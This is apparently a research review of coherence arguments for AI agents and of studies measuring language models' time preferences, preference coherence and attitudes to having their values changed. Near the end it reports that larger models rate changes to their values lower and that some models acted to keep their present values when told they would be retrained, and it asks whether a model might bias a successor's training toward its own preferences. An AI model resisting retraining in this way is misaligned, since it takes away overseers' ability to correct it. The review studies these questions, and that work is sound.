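Omohundro made an early coherence argument when he argued that an agent will waste resources unless it behaves as if maximising expected utility. The best developed dispute over such arguments is about completeness, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

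A person has a gap in their preferences if they cannot rank two things, such as a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still cannot rank them when a dollar is added to one. If they were indifferent, they would choose the one with the extra dollar. The hyperbolic agent has no such gap, since on any one day it can rank everything. The dispute matters here because it tests the general claim that agents will make themselves coherent through commitments.

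*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that agents with incomplete preferences will choose to make them complete. In its example, two people share a pizza and each can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy below both and the other ranks it above both. The pair therefore refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. Suppose (these numbers are not from the paper) that they are offered anchovy 100 times when they hold mushroom, and pepperoni 200 times when they hold anchovy. They agree in advance to always accept the first swap and to accept the second half the time. They still end up with anchovy 200 times, but the other 100 times they have pepperoni instead of mushroom, which both prefer.

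Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, because a system that has them can do better by committing or modifying itself until they are complete. They concede that it is odd for the pair in their model to consider only the current swap when trading but plan far ahead when making the agreement. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that something else does the planning beforehand, such as a designer, evolution or stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training. On that reading, the argument supports coherence through design or training, but provides little evidence about whether agents repair themselves.

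In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) denies that avoiding losses requires complete preferences. He went through the theorems that writers on AI safety cite and found none that shows this. Some don't mention losses, and the one that comes closest assumes completeness. He traces the claim to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, who he says overlooks completeness.

In the usual argument for completeness, an agent swaps A for B, and then B for a slightly worse version of A. If the agent cannot rank B against either version of A, it may make both swaps and end up worse off. Thornley answers that its preferences don't compel it to make both swaps. It can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This policy never requires it to act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. If it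 cannot foresee them, its loss comes from ignorance. An agent that doesn't notice such a loss also has no reason to rewrite itself.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned this into a set of proofs. Under his rule, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now and drops any that an earlier option clearly beat. He shows that an agent following the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects what happens.

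Wentworth replied that the rule only makes the agent complete its preferences sooner, because the agent picks a plan at the outset and then acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answers that picking a plan is different from preferring it. A mule that can't rank hay against water has to walk towards one of them, and we can soon predict where it will end up, but it could just as easily have picked the other. He also proves that if unforeseen options keep turning up, some choices will always remain arbitrary. Petersen seems right about preferences, but Wentworth's point still matters to anyone who wants to interrupt an agent halfway through a plan, because by then its behaviour may be as fixed as if its preferences were complete.

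Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that an agent with preference gaps must prefer one gamble to another if the first offers the same chances of better outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. Whichever way the coin fell, the agent cannot rank the two boxes' contents. But both boxes offer an even chance of the egg or the album, and the left one adds a dollar either way, so on their view the agent has to choose it. The agent can still have no preference between the egg and the album. Their claim is also about what rationality requires, and a trained system may not comply.

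Some researchers would rather leave an AI's preferences incomplete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people with competing aims often have to choose between options they cannot compare. A record of such choices would look like a complete ranking with some noise. A system trained to reproduce that ranking would be more coherent than the people it learned from.

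Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, disputes a different part of the argument. He suspects the case for completeness succeeds, at least for modelling AI behaviour. But he finds no comparable argument for continuity, another of the axioms, and he doubts that advanced AI will avoid every exploitable pattern. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet they survive in highly competitive markets. A weakness does no harm if nobody exploits it, and an agent with perfectly coherent preferences can still be defrauded or coerced. Coherence also takes computation and development effort that could be more useful elsewhere.

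Bales points out a drawback for an AI designing its successor. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a coherent successor has to lack one of those preferences. The successor might pay to get A instead of C, which its creator would regard as paying to be worse off. An agent with sliding weights doesn't have this problem. It can freeze its discount curve, which gives its successor exactly the ranking of dated outcomes it has now. So the case for self-repair is stronger for discounting than for circular preferences, though Bales finds it unclear whether AI systems would modify themselves to avoid exploitation.

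These objections still leave room for some pressure towards coherence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that advanced systems will face such pressure but need not become coherent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that competition may select agents that look like maximisers even if nobody designed them to, and warns that the classical theory assumes unlimited computing power. Bales expects agents to look most like maximisers in situations that resemble training. All of this fits selection better than self-repair, since an agent that had fixed its own discounting should be consistent in unfamiliar situations too.

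### An experiment that would tell them apart

No published experiment seems to have let a deep reinforcement-learning agent or a language model give up reward to bind itself. The nearest work comes from neuroscience. In *Don't Let Me Do That!*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) review their simulations of four simple learning models with hyperbolic discounting. The learner could enter a state that offered both a small early reward and a larger late one, or a state that offered only the late one. Only one of the four models committed itself by choosing the late-only state. It ran many exponential learners in parallel, each with its own discount rate. The other three discounted hyperbolically only in special cases, such as across a single step. *Discounting of reward sequences* mentions unpublished simulations in which a small change let one of those three commit too.

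Kurth-Nelson and Redish describe no penalty for committing, so the simulations don't show what the learner would have given up to do it. They also point out that commitment could arise purely from reinforcement, without the learner anticipating that it will change its mind. A learner that has committed many times and been rewarded for it may have acquired a habit.

A better experiment could use the choice between 16 and 30. The main difficulty is to stop training from removing the inconsistency first. An agent trained entirely on a score that starts on Monday will learn to wait. The experimenter therefore needs to train Monday's choices on a score that starts on Monday and Tuesday's choices on a score that starts on Tuesday, so that the agent reliably takes the 16 on Tuesday. The agent should also have a model of its environment, including a record of what it does on Tuesdays, but no experience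 of commitment.

The experimenter would then offer commitment in two forms. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) models commitment both as deleting an option and as paying in advance for a later reward. In the first form, the agent can pay on Monday to remove the 16. In the second, it gives up 2.10 on Monday and the experimenter adds 2.10 to Wednesday's 30. Tuesday's self would then value waiting at 16.05, so it would wait. The arrangement is worth 32.10/3 − 2.10 = 8.60 to Monday's self, more than the 8 it would otherwise get but less than the 10 a naive agent expects.

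| Agent | Tuesday's choice if left free | Most it would pay to remove the 16 | Accepts the prepaid bonus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.6 | waits | nothing | no |
| Hyperbolic score over whole episodes, sees the time | waits | nothing | no |
| Sliding hyperbolic weights, naive | takes 16 | nothing | no |
| Sliding hyperbolic weights, sophisticated | takes 16 | 2 | yes |

The price the sophisticated agent will pay should also vary with the date of the offer, in a way that can be calculated in advance from the discount curve. It should pay up to 2 one day before the choice, about 2.17 two days before and about 1.46 six days before. An agent that merely liked pressing the commitment button would be unlikely to match those numbers.

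*Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) describes a test in which the agent can pay to make its own rewards worse. In its example, an agent with β = 1/8 has three chances to do a task, and each time the task is worth 1.50 with probability 3/4 and 0.25 otherwise. Without a tax, the agent always takes the first chance and gets about 1.19 on average. A tax of 0.12 on doing the task (a figure chosen here for illustration) weighs more on the agent today than later, so the agent waits when the task is worth only 0.25, and its average rises to about 1.36 after tax. An agent that foresees this may pay in advance to be taxed, but one that believes it is consistent never will.

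The most informative measurement is how agents respond to their first offer of commitment, across many independently trained agents. If they give up close to the predicted amount before they have ever experienced commitment, they are using a forecast of their own behaviour. If they learn to do so only after hundreds of trials, reinforcement is enough to explain it. If they keep taking the 16 and never give up anything to commit, the experimenter can ask them what they expect to do on Tuesday, or read it from their value estimates. An agent that expects to wait is naive. An agent that correctly expects to take the 16, but won't give up even a small amount to prevent it, would be evidence against the assumption that agents judge their later choices by their present preferences.

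## Measurements of time preference and goal protection in language models

Many researchers have asked language models to choose between sooner and later rewards. Their results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: that a model's choices fit a hyperbolic discount curve, that its choices reverse as the dates approach, and that it would give something up to prevent the reversal.

Suppose a model discounts money by a factor of 1/(1+0.1t), where t is the delay in months. If it can have $1,000 now or $1,150 in two months, it values the later payment at $958 and takes the $1,000. If both payments are a year further away, it values them at about $455 and $479 and prefers to wait for the larger one.

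| Claim | Question that would test it | Answer from a sophisticated agent with this curve | Tested on language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choices fit a hyperbola | $1,000 now or a larger sum later, for many delays | needs $1,200 after two months, $2,200 after a year | yes, with mixed results |
| The choices reverse | $1,000 in 12 months or $1,150 in 14, then the same choice when the first date arrives | waits, then takes the $1,000 | only in part |
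| It would pay to prevent this | how much it would give up today to remove the $1,000 option | up to about $25 | apparently not |

An agent can discount hyperbolically without reversing its preferences or trying to prevent a reversal, if its discount weights are tied to calendar dates rather than to the delay from the present. Some agents whose preferences do reverse would not give anything up to prevent it.

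### Curves fitted to choices about money

The strongest evidence for the first claim comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and some multiple of it, from 0.5 to 30, after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the sum at which the model was equally likely to choose either option. If that sum is $2,000 for a one-year delay, the model gives money received in a year a weight of 1/2.

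A hyperbolic curve closely fit the weights GPT-4o gave to delayed rewards, while an exponential curve fit poorly. In models with greater general ability, the hyperbolic fit was better and the exponential fit was worse. But Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, so the trend describes only the remaining models. The sooner option was also always immediate, so the study could not observe a preference reversal.

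Earlier studies found models impatient. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less patient than people, and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever reward came first. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) asked nine models to choose between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. Only three models passed a basic test of preferring some money to none and valuing a payment less the longer it was delayed. All three discounted more steeply than people. Ross and colleagues assumed a hyperbolic curve, so they measured how steep it was but did not test whether another kind of curve fit better.

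Later models have often looked more patient. *EconEvals* (2025) asked models to choose for a user between money now and more money later, repeating each question 20 times and swapping the order of the options in half of the repetitions. For a one-year delay, Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted a lower interest rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and answered more consistently.

Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, estimated β and δ directly. They asked seven models what sum in one year, and what sum in ten years, would be as good as $100 today, running 100 trials per model. If the answers are X and Y, δ is the ninth root of X/Y, and β is 100/(δX). The median answers across models were $105 and $259. These give a δ of about 0.90 and a β of about 1.05, which is the opposite of present bias because it is above 1.

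Erdem and Ashok report that four models had a δ above 1, but their formula cannot give that result, because every model's median answer for ten years was larger than any model's median answer for one year. At 10% interest, $100 grows to $259 in ten years, so some models may have been calculating compound interest rather than expressing a preference for early rewards. That would be sensible from a financial adviser, but we would learn little from it about how the model weighs its own goals over time.

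Some models' choices do not follow a regular discount curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) varied both the delay and the premium for waiting. A model that requires a 20% premium to wait one month should require a larger one to wait three. In its fitted choices, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, instead required smaller premiums for longer delays. Most of the other models, from the Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, also lacked the expected pattern. The larger Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, though its implied discounting changed when it reasoned before answering. Reasoning made models more consistent on general tests of rational choice, so a model can do well on those tests and still have no stable attitude to delay.

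### How the question changes the answer

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, measured the patience of the same model, Qwen3-4B, in two ways. The first was a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money today and more money later. It produces a score, k, such that a reward delayed by t days keeps 1/(1+kt) of its value. Qwen3-4B scored 0.0025, compared with about 0.013 for people, which means a reward loses half its value at a delay of 400 days for the model and about 77 days for a person.

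The researchers then adjusted the later payment in each question until the model changed its answer. This gave Qwen3-4B a median k of 0.018, meaning that a reward loses half its value when delayed by about 56 days. By this measure, the model seemed slightly less patient than people, whereas it had earlier seemed five times as patient, but the human figure comes only from the questionnaire.

When Qwen3-4B had to reason before choosing, it often chose the immediate payment over every later one offered. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, 20 times as much. In one case it switched to waiting when the later payment rose from $924 to $925, even though it still wrote reasons for taking the money today. A model's explanation of its choice is therefore poor evidence of what produced the choice.

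Giving the model a character to play also changed its answers. When Qwen3-8B was told to reason first and answer as a heroin patient, it chose the later payment in 22 of the 27 questions, often because waiting would help with recovery. People with heroin dependence discount more steeply than others, so its answers seem to reflect what people write about recovery rather than how patients behave.

In a larger test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models 960 prompts each. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a payment of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. The table shows how often five of the models chose the ten-year payment when the prompt set no deadline.

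| Model | Six-month payment listed first | Ten-year payment listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly chose whichever option was presented second, so its 62% rate of choosing the later payment, averaged over both orders, is not good evidence of a mild preference for waiting.

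Mazeika and colleagues had met the same problem and interpreted it as indifference, since a model that must answer A or B but has no preference may always answer A. They found that averaging over both orders made a model's other choices easier to predict, which supports this interpretation. But indifference cannot explain every case. In some prompts the money had to arrive within one, two or five years, so only the six-month payment would be in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 still chose the ten-year payment about half the time, depending almost entirely on the order, and raising that payment from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference. If the model had understood that the ten-year payment would come too late, it would not have been indifferent. Even if it had missed this, the larger payment should have broken any tie, provided the model cared about the amount.

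Several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, passed this deadline test almost perfectly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models simply chose the early payment whenever the deadline was under ten years. Because the later payment always arrived after exactly ten years, this rule is also correct, so the test cannot distinguish a shortcut from an understanding of the deadline.

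Other preferences depend less on wording. Mazeika and colleagues translated their general questions into seven languages and varied the spelling, phrasing and labels. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked the outcomes in much the same way across these versions. The researchers did not report such checks for the discount curves. In the 2023 study, the GPT models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which often do not mark the future tense.

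### Near pairs and distant pairs

To test a person for preference reversals, an experimenter has to ask about rewards on the same two dates twice, some time apart. A language model can be tested with two separate prompts on the same day. Its parameters do not change between conversations, and a prompt that mentions only delays gives it no calendar date on which its discounting could depend. It should therefore answer the same prompt the same way next month, which makes its choices time-invariant in Halevy's sense. If delaying both rewards equally also changes its ranking of them, its preferences are time-inconsistent. This method fails for an agent that keeps a record of its plans, because a prompt given later would include the earlier decision.

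Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They gave 20 models separate prompts about a near pair of rewards and a distant pair. Each model took 1,000 tests, set in 200 management scenarios. On a scale from −1 to 1, where random answers average 0, the models' mean score for hyperbolic discounting was 0.24. Phi-3.5 scored 0.80, Qwen2.5 72B 0.42, GPT-4o 0.22 and GPT-4o mini 0.03.

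A model can have a positive score without reversing its preference. The usual formula divides the difference between the two answers by the larger one, so a model that rated its leaning towards the sooner reward as 7 for the near pair and 6 for the distant pair would score about 0.14, despite preferring the sooner reward both times. The averages show that most of these models leaned more towards the sooner reward when the pair was near, but not how many choices reversed. All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable.

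Tak and colleagues' prompts could show whether a model's preference reverses when both payments are delayed equally. They include a choice between $20 today and $25 in two weeks, and another between $20 in two weeks and $25 in four, along with six other pairs of sums. But the formula they fitted contains only the premium and the gap between the two dates. Without a term for the delay before the sooner payment, it gives the same prediction for both choices, so any reversal would look like noise. Comparing the original answers pair by pair would test for reversals directly.

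A model that reverses its preferences may be copying people, since it learned from human writing. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) describes a bias towards the present as a robust finding about human choices.

Telling a model to avoid bias does not reliably help. In *CogBias* (2026), such instructions improved accuracy on some other biases but reduced three models' average accuracy on questions about hyperbolic discounting from 42.8% to 21.8%. A model may therefore recognise the name of a bias and still be unable to correct it, which makes the first premise of the argument for self-modification harder to satisfy.

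### Changing a model's patience from outside

The third premise is that the agent can change its later self's preferences, but a language model has no discount factor in its code to edit. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for what plays that role in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They ran the model on two similar prompts that led to different choices, copied one component's internal activity from the first run into the second, and checked whether the answer changed. The components with the largest effects were in the second half of the network. One of the most important was the attention step in layer 24, which combines information from different parts of the prompt.

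They also pushed the model towards short-term or long-term answers by finding a direction in its internal activity that separates the two, then adding a multiple of that direction while the model was running. At the best setting, the relative odds of a long-term answer rose about 3.4 times, and pushing the other way favoured short-term answers. A slightly stronger push degraded the model's writing. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applies the same technique to questions a user might ask, such as whether to take an offer now or a larger one later, with 768 answers for each condition. It reports that a direction learned from general short-term and long-term answers also works on these questions about money.

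These experiments suggest that changing a model's patience does not require retraining it, although the model did not make the change itself. Steering at a fixed strength makes the model more or less patient at every moment, but a time-inconsistent agent would want a frozen discount curve, which has to depend on how much time has passed since the change. To imitate that curve, somebody would have to adjust the steering strength as the dates approached.

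### Coherence and attitudes to changed values

The coherence of models' preferences has been tested more broadly than their time preference. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They fitted an average utility and a spread to each outcome to predict these choices as accurately as possible. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Circular preferences also became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

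Larger models also agreed more with each other, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. None of the models could edit itself during the study, so the trend is evidence that training can produce coherence, but not that agents repair themselves. The models also had to pick one option every time, so the results don't settle whether rational agents must have complete preferences.

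The same study measured how models rate having their values changed. The researchers took pairs of outcomes that a model had already ranked and added a new outcome in which the model's preference between the two had flipped. They counted a flip as more severe if the model had ranked the two outcomes further apart. As models grew larger, they increasingly rated severe flips below mild ones.

An agent that judged its later choices by its present preferences, as the second premise requires, would produce this pattern. But the models were only rating descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not show that models actively resist such changes. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research found that some models act to keep their present values when told they will be retrained.

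No evidence seems to link either finding to time preference. The preference flips that the models rated were between arbitrary outcomes, and retraining is a change that developers make. A perfectly consistent agent would also have reason to object to both. To test for a link, an experimenter could describe a flip that the model's own discount curve predicts, such as wanting now to wait for $1,150 but preferring, next year, to take $1,000 at once. If the model gave that future a low rating, the experimenter could offer to prevent it at a price.

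### Who chooses the next model's preferences

Models already help to train other models, and in one experiment in *Utility Engineering*, one model supplied the preferences used to train another. To replace the preferences of Llama 3.1 8B with those of a citizens' assembly, Mazeika and colleagues had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, play six people per question, using profiles drawn from American census data. They then trained the smaller model to match the votes on about 10,000 questions. On new questions, its agreement with the simulated majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

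The larger model therefore determined much of what the smaller one came to prefer. But it did so on researchers' instructions, answering as people it had been assigned to play rather than passing on its own ranking. No study seems to have tested whether a model given such a job would bias the answers towards its own preferences, or towards the dates to which it currently gives the most weight. A test would need to record the model's own choices first, then compare them with the answers it wrote for its successor.
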